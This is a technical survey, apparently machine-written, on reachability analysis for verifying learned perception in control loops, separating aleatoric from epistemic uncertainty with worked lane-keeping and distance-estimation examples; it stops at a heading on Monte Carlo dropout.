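# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in reachability-based verification of learned perception

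## Perception in the control loop, reachable sets and two kinds of uncertainty

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a moving system can enter, given where it may start and what may disturb it. Engineers use it to prove safety. If none of the computed states is a collision, no collision can happen within the period the computation covers. Many robots, cars and aircraft now steer by learned perception. A neural network turns camera images or LiDAR scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses) into a few numbers, such as the distance to the middle of the lane, and a controller acts on those numbers. The numbers are sometimes wrong, so a safety proof for such a machine has to specify how wrong they can be.

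Reachability analysis and the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty developed separately. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, trace reachability analysis back to the automatic checking of discrete systems in the early 1980s. Its extension to continuous motion gained ground in the 1990s, and the first tools for nontrivial continuous dynamics appeared in the early 2000s. Work on neural controllers came later. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, counted only a handful of methods that computed reachable sets for control loops containing a neural network, and he listed realistic cameras and LiDAR among the open problems. The terms aleatoric and epistemic come from the study of probability. They became popular in machine learning after papers by Gal, Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017, according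 to Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*.

### The loop as equations

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write one time step $k$ of such a system as follows:

$$z_k = p(x_k), \qquad y_k = nn(z_k) = g(x_k) + v_k, \qquad u_k = h(y_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

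Here $x_k$ is the state, for instance position, heading and speed. The map $p$ represents the sensor and the scene together, and produces the reading $z_k$, an image or a scan. The network $nn$ turns the reading into an estimate $y_k$. The correct output is $g(x_k)$, the true value of the quantity of interest, and the perception error $v_k$ is the difference between $y_k$ and $g(x_k)$. The controller $h$ picks an action $u_k$, and the dynamics $f$ give the next state. Engineers usually know $f$ and $h$ well, but they do not know $p$.

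Splitting the estimate into the true value plus an error $v_k$ assumes nothing, since $v_k$ is defined as the difference between the two. Lighting, weather and other traffic change the image without changing the vehicle's own state, and $v_k$ includes their effects on the estimate. The next step, specifying which values $v_k$ can take, does require assumptions.

### Why the analysis leaves the camera out

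One could model $p$ itself and analyse it together with the network and the controller. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out that for a camera there is no formula to start from. The pinhole camera and LiDAR ray tracing are geometric idealisations simple enough for a verifier to handle, but Geng and colleagues note that they miss effects such as reflected LiDAR rays. A learned image generator can imitate more of what a real sensor produces. However, the verifier must then propagate whole sets of images through the generator and the network at every step, and the guarantee holds for the real vehicle only to the extent that the generated images are faithful.

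This route is no longer hopeless. On an emergency-braking benchmark with grayscale images, the best earlier verifier left 38% of the state space undecided; Akinwande and colleagues decided all of it, and over 80% of the colour version. But these are benchmark systems, and much of the literature takes a cheaper course and drops the image altogether. Substituting the equations into each other leaves

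$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\; h(g(x_k) + v_k)), \qquad v_k \in V$$

where $V$ is a set of permitted errors. The verifier now has one or two unknown numbers per step in place of an image.

How conservative this makes the analysis depends on $V$. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, argue that assuming a bounded additive error loses no generality, because the bound can always be made large enough to contain every error met in deployment. That is true, but nobody knows in advance how large the bound must be. Geng and colleagues criticize earlier work for setting its noise bound by hand, since there is no formal guarantee without evidence for the bound. They add that using one bound for all states is unnecessarily conservative, since camera images may blur at high speed and LiDAR rays may reflect only when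 the sensor faces certain surfaces.

### Forward and backward reachability

The forward reachable set at a given step contains every state the system can be in at that step. Starting from a set $X_0$ of possible initial states, one computes

$$X_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, h(g(x)+v)) \;:\; x \in X_k,\; v \in V \,\}$$

and checks each $X_k$ against the failure set $F$, which contains the collisions, lane departures and whatever else must not happen. The union of these sets over a period is the forward reachable tube.

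Backward analysis starts from the failure and works backwards in time. Lin and colleagues define the backward reachable tube as the set of states $x$ such that, for every control signal, there exists a disturbance signal that brings the system into $F$ before the time horizon ends. From any state outside the tube, some control signal keeps the system safe against the worst disturbance. This standard definition leaves the choice of control open and assumes that the control is chosen with access to the true state, which a vehicle with a camera does not have. Lin and colleagues therefore fix the controller and treat the perception error as another disturbance. The condition "for every control signal" then drops out, and the tube contains every state from which some sequence of permitted errors and disturbances leads to failure under this controller.

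### One step of a small example

Take a car with lateral offset $x$, in metres from the lane centre. A camera network outputs $y = x + v$, and the steering corrects a fixed fraction $K$ of the estimate, so that

$$x_{next} = x - K \cdot y$$

Suppose $K = 0.4$, the car starts within 0.5 m of the centre, the error stays within 0.1 m, and an offset of 0.9 m or more counts as leaving the lane.

Substituting $y$ gives $x_{next} = 0.6x - 0.4v$, whose magnitude is at most $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$ m. The interval of possible offsets has shrunk from ±0.5 m to ±0.34 m.

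A verifier may not be able to make this substitution if the controller is itself a large neural network. A simple tool then computes only the range of the controller's output. Here $y$ lies within ±0.6 m, so the correction $K \cdot y$ lies within ±0.24 m. Adding that range to the range of $x$ gives ±0.74 m. The interval grows because the tool includes combinations of $x$ and $y$ that cannot occur. Reaching 0.74 m would require the car to be 0.5 m to one side of the centre while the estimate puts it 0.6 m to the other side, an error of 1.1 m, which is eleven times the permitted maximum.

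| Step | Half-width of the exact interval (m) | Half-width with $x$ and $y$ treated as independent (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.55 |

By step 2 the cruder interval extends past the edge of the lane, while the exact one keeps shrinking towards ±0.1 m, which is the error bound. This limit is the same for any $K$ between 0 and 1, because a constant error of 0.1 m moves the car 0.1 m off centre and keeps it there. A smaller gain only makes this happen more slowly.

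### Soundness and conservatism

An analysis is sound if the set it computes, called an over-approximation, contains every state the system can reach. It is conservative to the degree that the set also includes states the system cannot reach. Both columns of the table are sound, and the right-hand column is very conservative.

If an over-approximation of the reachable set does not intersect the failure set, the system is safe under the stated assumptions. If it does intersect, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the over-approximation may be too loose. Proving that the system is unsafe requires either an actual failing trajectory or an under-approximation, a set that contains only reachable states, that intersects the failure set. Akinwande and colleagues accordingly sort regions of starting states into verified, falsified (a simulated run from the region fails)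 and unresolved. A backward computation must over-approximate the set of states that can lead to failure, and the system is safe if the starting states lie outside that set.

Reachable sets usually have to be approximated. Althoff and colleagues note that for many kinds of system, including some linear systems with constrained inputs, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a state is reachable. Because each step starts from the previous step's oversized set, the over-approximation grows, which *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) calls the wrapping effect. Everett adds that in a neural feedback loop, over-approximation of the network's output also carries over into its next input.

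Most remedies try to keep track of which values belong together. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) warns against the shortcut in the lane example, which computes the state and control terms separately and then adds the two sets. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes preserving such dependencies at each time step as a key challenge of the field. A two-dimensional example in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) shows how much these dependencies matter. The system is stable without its controller, which only makes it converge faster. An analysis that uses only the range of the controller's output cannot find any box around the origin that the system provably never leaves. The same paper certifies every box whose side ratio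 is between 1/2 and 5/2 by using the controller's dependence on the state.

Splitting the car's starting interval into ten pieces 0.1 m wide and applying the crude method to each also lowers the bound, from 0.74 m to 0.38 m, close to the exact 0.34 m. The new bound comes from the outermost piece, where offsets from 0.4 to 0.5 m give estimates between 0.3 and 0.6 m and next offsets between 0.16 and 0.38 m. This takes ten times as much computation, which is still little in one dimension, but each additional state variable multiplies the number of pieces.

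None of this protects against a wrong $V$. Suppose the error can reach 1.2 m because the network tracks the wrong line on the road. Working backwards from the lane edge with the steering rule fixed, we find that the car can fail within one step from any offset of 0.7 m or more, within two steps from about 0.37 m or more, and within three steps from anywhere, including the exact centre. (If the controller were free to choose any correction and knew the true offset, it could return the car to the centre at once, and the tube would contain only the failure set.) The proof based on 0.1 m is still mathematically correct, but it applies only to a car whose perception error stays within 0.1 m.

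### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An error of a few centimetres that changes from frame to frame and an error of 1.2 m on a strange piece of road have different causes and call for different responses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain the distinction in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with a coin and a word. The outcome of a coin toss is random, so even the best model can give only probabilities. A reader may be just as uncertain whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary can resolve that uncertainty.

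Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the scene or the sensor that more training data would not remove. In perception, low sun on a wet road can wash out the lane line until the image fits several different offsets, and electronic noise in the sensor changes the pixels between two exposures of the same scene. More such images would teach a network how widely the true offset varies but would not reduce the variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned or the analyst does not know, and more or better data could reduce it. Suppose a network's training images all show white lane lines, and the car reaches roadworks where temporary yellow lines are painted across the old white ones. The lane's position is not random, but the training data did not constrain the network to give the right output for images like these.

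For quantities with a variance, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$, the variance of the outcome $Y$ given the input $x$, and all other uncertainty as epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into model uncertainty, which is about whether the chosen class of models contains a good answer, and approximation uncertainty, which is about how close training on limited data has come to the best model in that class. For large neural networks, they expect model uncertainty to matter little, because such networks can represent almost anything, and approximation uncertainty to be high wherever data is sparse.

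In a control loop, the "input" in that definition can be the image or the vehicle's state. The perception network takes an image, but the reachability computation above uses only states, so it depends on how the error varies when the vehicle is in a given state. A network that fails on every image of yellow lines fails systematically, but those failures look random and occasional to an analyst who records only offset and error.

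The two kinds of uncertainty also act differently over time. In the lane example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m gives the car's offset a long-run standard deviation of only 0.05 m, because successive errors partly cancel. A misread marking gives much the same error in every frame, so the errors don't cancel and the whole error passes into the offset. Glare falls between these cases because it is aleatoric but can last for seconds. A worst-case set $V$ does not distinguish between the two kinds and covers errors of either if it is large enough, but one has to assume that it is large enough for roads that nobody has recorded.

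### Where the boundary lies

Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, treat the limited information available to a driving system, including what other objects hide from its sensors, as aleatoric and the network's inaccuracies as epistemic. But a second camera mounted elsewhere might see past the obstruction, which would make that uncertainty reducible. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, makes the general point that measuring additional features can reduce the supposedly irreducible part. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the labels have meaning only once the inputs, the outputs, the class of models and the distribution of the data are fixed. They also note that adding inputs lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. If the lane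 car's setting is fixed as a single forward camera, one frame at a time, and a network trained on motorways with white lines, then the uncertainty from glare is aleatoric and the uncertainty from the yellow marking is epistemic. Adding a radar makes some of the glare uncertainty reducible, and therefore epistemic.

Even with the setting fixed, "reducible" is ambiguous. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a minimal example in which all training examples come from situation A, where the labels are fair coin flips. In situation B, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything in A. The uncertainty about B is therefore one bit, all of it epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. More examples from A would never reduce this uncertainty, but one example from B would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty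 is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and how data is gathered, and distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found that researchers variously define epistemic uncertainty through variances, information gain and the density of training data near an input. These quantities need not agree, so a claim that a method "handles epistemic uncertainty" means little unless the reader knows which one the method computes.

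The yellow marking is much like Young's situation B. If one frame in a million from a fleet's ordinary driving shows such a marking, another hundred thousand frames will most likely contain none and leave the network's error at the roadworks unchanged. Filming at a roadworks site for an afternoon could change that error.

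## Deciding what the certificate claims

A certificate is a proved statement that the system stays safe, together with its assumptions and any probability attached to it. The lane car's certificate was that the car stays in its lane if every error stays within 0.1 m, and it included no probability. Once an engineer distinguishes random errors from those caused by what the network has not learned, "the car stays in its lane" can mean several things. How the computation should treat each error depends on which meaning the engineer wants to prove.

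### Four forms of guarantee

Let $F$ again be the failure set, $X_0$ the set of starting states and $T$ the number of steps. A worst-case guarantee demands safety for every permitted sequence of errors:

$$x_k \notin F \quad \text{for all } k \le T, \text{ all } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and all } v_0, \dots, v_{T-1} \in V$$

Aleatoric and epistemic errors both go into the set $V$, so the engineer needs to know only how large an error can be, not how often it occurs or how long it lasts. But random sensor noise rarely has a hard bound. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers on guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems and criticizes fixed bounds for often leaving the degree of assurance unclear. If an engineer chooses $V$ to contain 99.9% of recorded errors, and errors are independent, only 37% of 1,000-frame runs stay inside $V$ throughout.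 The proof is correct but does not apply to the other 63%.

The next form puts a probability on the whole trajectory:

$$\Pr(x_k \notin F \text{ for all } k \le T) \ge 1-\delta$$

Aleatoric error now enters as a probability distribution. The formula has no separate place for epistemic uncertainty, so the engineer either takes the distribution as known or proves the inequality for every distribution in some set. The certificate has to state that distribution or set, how errors in successive frames depend on each other, and how long the run lasts. The length matters because a car with a 99% chance of getting safely through each ten-second stretch, independently of the others, has less than a 3% chance of getting safely through an hour.

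A pointwise guarantee looks almost the same but is much weaker:

$$\Pr(x_k \notin F) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for each } k \le T$$

With $\delta$ = 1% and 100 instants, the pointwise form holds if one run in a hundred is in the failure set at every instant and the others never enter it, so 99% of runs are safe. It also holds if every run enters the failure set at exactly one instant, a different one for each hundredth of the runs, so no run is safe. The chance of a failure somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each instant, so an engineer can get the trajectory form by proving the pointwise form with $\delta$ divided by the number of instants.

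Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, prove the pointwise form for robots that act on an estimate of their state, and acknowledge that they do not prove the stronger one. They treat measurement noise as Gaussian and physical disturbances as bounded, and assume that the estimator's stated uncertainty is correct. Epistemic uncertainty about the sensor therefore enters only through that last assumption. The two forms differ because the dynamics in such models let a trajectory pass through an obstacle and come out again, so a system that is safe at the last instant may have failed earlier. If a failed system stayed failed in the model, the difference would vanish.

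*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles both a bounded error and a Gaussian error, and its guarantee covers the whole horizon. The computed sets contain the true reachable sets at every step through $k$ with probability at least $(1-\delta)^{k+1}$. Each step's disturbance contributes one factor of $1-\delta$, while the unknown system model contributes only one because it stays the same throughout. At $\delta$ = 1%, the bound falls to 36% after 100 steps, so a useful certificate needs a far smaller $\delta$.

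The fourth form nests one probability inside another:

$$\Pr_{D}\left[\,\Pr_{\tau}(\tau \text{ is safe}) \ge 1-\beta\,\right] \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole trajectory and $D$ is the data from which the engineer built the model. The inner probability covers aleatoric uncertainty about what happens on a particular run. The outer probability covers the epistemic uncertainty that comes from having a finite sample. If 1,000 teams each collected a dataset and followed the same procedure with $\alpha$ = 5%, at least about 950 of them would get a true statement about how often the system is safe. Each team's statement is either true or false, and nobody can tell which from that team's dataset alone. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for camera-based systems, using a model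 whose transition probabilities are known only to within intervals estimated from the data.

Engineers who assess structures already distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) defines the probability of failure as a random variable whenever epistemic uncertainty is present.

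Keeping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separate lets the engineer see whether to collect more data or build a better system. Averaging over datasets would combine them into a single probability of failure, which is at most about 6% when $\alpha$ = 5% and $\beta$ = 1%. The same figure would result if every manufacturer's cars failed on 6% of trips, or if one manufacturer in twenty sold cars that failed on every trip and everyone else's failed on 1%. More data would help in the second case but not in the first.

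However, the outer probability does not cover all epistemic uncertainty. Peper and colleagues assume that the data consist of independent trajectories from the environment they certify. If the yellow roadworks marking never occurs in that environment, it has no effect on $\alpha$. In Young's terms, $\alpha$ accounts for the ignorance that more of the same data would reduce. To extend the guarantee to a new environment, Peper and colleagues need trajectories from it, and they attach a separate confidence to the match.

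### Why adding the two variances is unsound

An engineer who has one variance for aleatoric uncertainty and another for epistemic uncertainty may be tempted to add them and treat the sum as sensor noise. The lane car shows what goes wrong. Let the error be $v = b + w$, where $b$ is a fixed but unknown bias of at most 0.3 m in either direction, and $w$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, independent from frame to frame. With a steering gain of $K = 0.2$, the car's offset follows

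$$x_{k+1} = 0.8\,x_k - 0.2\,b - 0.2\,w_k$$

With the noise set to zero, the car settles where $x = 0.8x - 0.2b$, which gives $x = -b$. The bias alone therefore shifts the car by up to 0.3 m, just as the constant error of 0.1 m shifted it by 0.1 m in the earlier example.

For the noise, let $s$ be the standard deviation of the offset in steady state. Each step multiplies the old variance by $0.8^2$ and adds $0.2^2$ times the variance of the new noise, so

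$$s^2 = 0.64\,s^2 + 0.04 \times 0.09, \qquad s^2 = \frac{0.0036}{0.36} = 0.01, \qquad s = 0.1 \text{ m}$$

The loop averages successive errors, which cuts the noise to a third. Adding three standard deviations of noise to the largest shift gives a bound of 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 m.

The two can also be merged by giving $b$ a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the largest possible for a quantity confined to ±0.3 m. The total variance is then 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 m², and the standard deviation is 0.424 m. Because all of it is now treated as independent noise, the loop reduces the standard deviation to 0.141 m. Three standard deviations are 0.42 m.

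The remaining option is to treat all of the error, including the noise, as adversarial. If we cut the noise off at three standard deviations, the error is at most 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 m. A constant error of 1.2 m shifts the car by 1.2 m. No other sequence of errors can shift it further, because a car within 1.2 m of the centre is still within 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.2 m after the next step.

| Treatment of bias and noise | Bound on the offset (m) | Frames beyond the bound if the bias is 0.3 m |
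|---|---|---|
| Bias as a set, noise as a distribution | 0.60 | 0.13% |
| Both as one independent noise | 0.42 | 11% |
| Both as an adversary | 1.20 | practically none |

Gaussian noise exceeds three standard deviations in 0.27% of cases, but the car exceeds 0.42 m about forty times as often as that, so an engineer who reports 0.42 m as a three-sigma bound understates the risk. The 1.2 m bound is safe but twice as wide as it needs to be. To get from 0.3 m to just past 1 m, the car would need seven frames in a row with noise of three standard deviations in the same direction, which has a probability of about one in $10^{20}$. Because the lane edge is at 0.9 m, the excess width prevents the adversarial analysis from certifying the car.

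The probability attached to the 0.6 m bound applies to a single frame. For the bound to hold across 1,000 frames with 99% probability, the engineer can allow each frame a failure probability of 0.001%. This takes 4.3 standard deviations and widens the bound to 0.73 m, which is still inside the lane.

A smaller gain makes merging even more misleading. The loop multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by $\sqrt{K/(2-K)}$ and passes on a constant bias in full. At $K = 0.1$ the correct bound is 0.51 m, while the merged figure is 0.29 m, less than the shift from the bias alone. A car with the full bias would be outside the merged three-sigma bound more than half the time. An engineer who trusted the merged figure would conclude that the bound can be made as small as desired by reducing the gain.

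Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, found the same effect in simulation. They compared two systems of the form $x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + \theta + w_k$, one with a random $\theta$ that stays constant throughout a run and the other with a new $\theta$ drawn at every step. The two are indistinguishable over a single step, but in 20,000 simulated runs the constant $\theta$ spread the trajectories much more widely. From the equation, the long-run spread due to $\theta$ is 20 times the standard deviation of $\theta$ when it is constant and 3.2 times when it is redrawn. Hewing and colleagues add that many established prediction methods for Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions, often used to learn a system's dynamics from data) treat a constant $\theta$ as if it were redrawn at every step. Ridderbusch,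 Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, report the same unjustified independence assumption in earlier work and extend the analysis to continuous time.

### Errors that persist and errors that are new each time

The analysis should therefore represent persistent errors as sets or unknown parameters, and use distributions only for errors that change independently from step to step.

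The bias $b$ can have a distribution too, as long as the analysis keeps it constant within each run. Second-order Monte Carlo simulation does this with an outer loop that draws a bias and an inner loop that simulates many runs with that bias and new noise. This avoids the mistake in the 0.42 m figure, but it needs a distribution for the bias, which is usually unavailable. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, count systematic measurement error as ignorance and warn that second-order Monte Carlo often requires unjustified assumptions. *What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* (1996) argues that, if probabilities are frequencies, Monte Carlo methods cannot propagate partial ignorance at all.

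Ferson illustrates the problem in a set of slides. If all we know is that A lies between 2 and 4 and B between 3 and 5, we can conclude only that A + B lies between 5 and 9. Giving A and B uniform distributions would make sums near 7 look more likely than sums near 5 or 9, even though we had learned nothing more about A or B. With dozens of such inputs, the total would look almost certain. A uniform distribution for the lane car's bias would likewise imply a 90% chance that the bias is below 0.27 m, but that figure would come entirely from the choice of distribution.

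A distribution is reasonable when a real population exists. A factory might measure the camera's mounting angle on thousands of cars to learn how the resulting bias varies. It could then make a claim about the fleet, such as "99% of our cars stay in their lane on 99.9% of trips". A car whose camera is mounted at an extreme angle has the same bias on every trip, so the fleet's average failure rate would not describe that car.

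This rule sorts errors by how long they last, not by whether they are aleatoric or epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatoric otherwise. Glare that lasts for seconds causes persistent errors, but the uncertainty is aleatoric for a fixed camera. An undertrained network may react erratically to road texture and give a different error in every frame. This uncertainty is epistemic because more training would remove it, but the errors can behave much like noise over time. An engineer therefore has to check the recorded errors for correlation between frames instead of relying on the label.

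### Is real epistemic error ever constant or adversarial?

A practitioner might reply that both idealisations are wrong, because the error caused by a network's epistemic uncertainty changes with the scene and is not adversarial.

The first half of the reply is true but helps less than one might expect. Suppose the bias wanders, with a correlation of $r$ between neighbouring frames, $r^2$ between frames two apart, and so on. The offset is a weighted sum of past errors, and adding up the contributions of all pairs shows that the loop multiplies the standard deviation of such an error by

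$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{2-K} \cdot \frac{1+(1-K)r}{1-(1-K)r}}$$

With $K = 0.2$, the factor is 0.33 for independent errors, 0.51 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.83 for $r = 0.9$. An error with $r = 0.9$ fades over roughly ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second, yet it passes through the loop almost in full. An error therefore counts as constant if it lasts longer than the controller takes to respond, and a misread marking easily lasts that long.

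Any sequence of errors within ±0.3 m moves the lane car by at most 0.3 m, so the bound also covers a bias that drifts or jumps. This holds because the controller approaches the centre from one side. If the steering overcorrects, with $K = 1.5$, a constant bias of 0.3 m still shifts the car by 0.3 m, but a bias that alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 m can swing it out to 0.9 m on each side. In that case, an engineer with good grounds for believing that the bias is constant should treat it as an unknown parameter. Computing the reachable set for each possible value and taking the union gives a much tighter result than letting the bias take any value in the set at every step.

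The complaint about adversaries has more merit, because the size of the error varies with the vehicle's state. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives each region of the state space its own error bound. The bounds are still sets, but an adversary can no longer use the largest error everywhere. On a benchmark in which a car climbs a hill, this method produced significantly smaller reachable sets than methods with time-dependent bounds.

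Hewing and colleagues offer a probabilistic alternative that models the unknown part of the dynamics as a random function of the state. The function acts like a constant bias if it varies slowly and like noise if it varies quickly. Their method tracks the correlation between every pair of steps, so the computation grows with the square of the horizon instead of in proportion to it. The same idea could describe perception error. A lane-keeping car near its resting point has almost the same offset in every frame, so an error that depends smoothly on the offset would hardly change, and a constant bias would be a good model after all. But someone has to choose how quickly the random function varies, and setting it to vary too quickly brings back the 0.42 m mistake.

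So the reply is a good argument for narrower sets, provided that data support them. It is no argument for adding the variances.

### The assumptions to write down

Li and colleagues describe an assumption as the link between a proof about a model and a claim about a real machine. The claim holds if the proof is correct and the assumption is true of that machine in its environment. Of the labels they gave to the assumptions in their survey, 54% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. They acknowledge that their search may have missed case studies on perception, and that they may have counted some assumptions about sensors under their broad label for abstraction. Even so, safety guarantees relied on perception assumptions less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance did, which is the reverse of what one would hope for.

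For the lane car, a certificate should state at least the following:

- The starting offsets and the number of frames it covers. Li and colleagues found that many safety guarantees hold only from a declared starting region, which makes it hard to compare one controller with another.
- The steering rule, the vehicle's dynamics and the delay between image and steering, and whether the proof takes them as exact. Peper and colleagues, for example, assume a known controller and known dynamics.
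- The bound on the bias and the distribution of the noise, with the data behind each number.
- Which errors persist, and which are independent from frame to frame. The model of Peper and colleagues draws the environment anew at every time step, so it has no way to represent rain that lasts for a whole drive.
- Where the data came from (roads, weather, light, camera), how the engineers sampled it, and the claim that the car will drive in the same conditions. Li and colleagues use this claim as a standard example of an assumption, because tests for distribution shift can refute it.
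- What happens when perception returns no estimate at all. A dropped frame has no error $v$, so no bound on $v$ covers it. Li and colleagues praise a paper by Yang and Ozay that proves safety only if at most $k$ measurements are missing in any $m$ consecutive ones.
- What each probability counts (frames, runs or datasets) and over what period.

Li and colleagues also ask for a short sensitivity analysis, which takes one line for the lane car. At $K = 0.2$, the loop reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a third, and the bound allows for three of these reduced standard deviations. The bound therefore equals the largest bias plus the original standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 0.3 m, the bound stays inside the lane edge at 0.9 m as long as the bias is below 0.6 m. The network that tracked the wrong line had an error of 1.2 m, twice that limit.

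## Estimating the two uncertainties from a perception network

The lane car's certificate required a limit on the bias and a standard deviation for the noise. An engineer can measure both from recorded drives with accurate position data, but the results are averages over those drives, and the error varies with the camera image. Researchers therefore developed networks that output a measure of uncertainty with every estimate. The standard methods (variance outputs, ensembles, dropout and evidential regression) date from before 2021. Much of the work since then has tested whether they correctly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

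The example in this section is a network that estimates the distance $d$ to the car ahead from a camera image $z$.

### A mean and a variance

An ordinary regression network minimises the squared error. It learns the average distance for images of a given kind, but not how widely the true distance scatters around that average. A mean-variance network has a second output. For each image it gives a mean $\mu(z)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(z)$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true distance under a Gaussian with those parameters:

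$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(d-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance. Suppose the error on one training image is 0.5 m. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 10.2 for a predicted variance of 0.01 m², −0.2 for 0.25 m² and 1.6 for 25 m². Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives a minimum at $\sigma^2 = (d-\mu)^2$, so over many similar images the best variance is the average squared error, which the network can learn without noise labels.

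This variance is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, but it can also include systematic error. Noise of 0.4 m and a systematic error of 0.3 m give 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 m², the same as noise of 0.5 m alone. If the training distances come from a LiDAR, the variance also includes the LiDAR's errors. A large network can also memorise its training images, which shrinks the residuals and makes the reported variance too small.

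The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu-d)/\sigma^2$, so an image with a large predicted variance has little effect on the mean during training, and the network may treat a difficult image as noisy instead of learning it. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) reports that a reweighted loss, β-NLL, improves the estimates of both uncertainties.

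The variance output does not measure epistemic uncertainty. On an image unlike any in the training data, $\sigma^2$ is an extrapolation, just as $\mu$ is.

### Ensembles and the law of total variance

To build an ensemble, an engineer trains several networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The networks learn to give similar outputs on familiar images, but training doesn't constrain their outputs in this way on unfamiliar ones, such as images of the yellow roadworks marking. On those images, the outputs depend on the starting weights and may differ widely. The engineer uses this disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

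The law of total variance combines it with the variances that the networks report. Pick one network $m$ at random and draw a distance from its Gaussian. For that network, the expected value of $d^2$ is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging over the networks gives

$$E[d^2] = E_m[\sigma_m^2] + E_m[\mu_m^2]$$

Subtracting the square of the overall mean, $(E_m[\mu_m])^2$, from both sides leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \underbrace{E_m[\sigma_m^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m(\mu_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

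Suppose five networks each output a variance of 0.25 m². On a motorway they predict 20.1, 19.8, 20.4, 19.9 and 20.3 m. The mean is 20.1 m, and the squared deviations from it average 0.26 / 5 = 0.052 m². At roadworks they predict 14, 22, 18, 25 and 21 m. The mean is 20 m, and the squared deviations average 70 / 5 = 14 m².

| Scene | Mean (m) | Aleatoric variance (m²) | Epistemic variance (m²) | Total standard deviation (m) |
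|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20.1 | 0.25 | 0.052 | 0.55 |
| Roadworks | 20.0 | 0.25 | 14 | 3.77 |

A controller that received only the mean would brake almost identically in both scenes.

The sum is the correct variance for a single frame. But the next image looks nearly the same, so the five networks' predictions will differ in nearly the same way. Treating the sum as noise that is independent between frames would repeat the mistake that produced the lane car's 0.42 m bound.

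Five predictions are also a small sample. If the outputs of such networks follow a Gaussian, a 95% confidence interval for the variance behind the roadworks predictions runs from about 6 to 145 m². *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling noise alone limits the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty to roughly 0.7 with ten predictions and 0.97 with 128. A rank correlation of 1 means that the estimated and true values order the inputs identically, and 0 means that the orderings are unrelated.

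### Monte Carlo dropout

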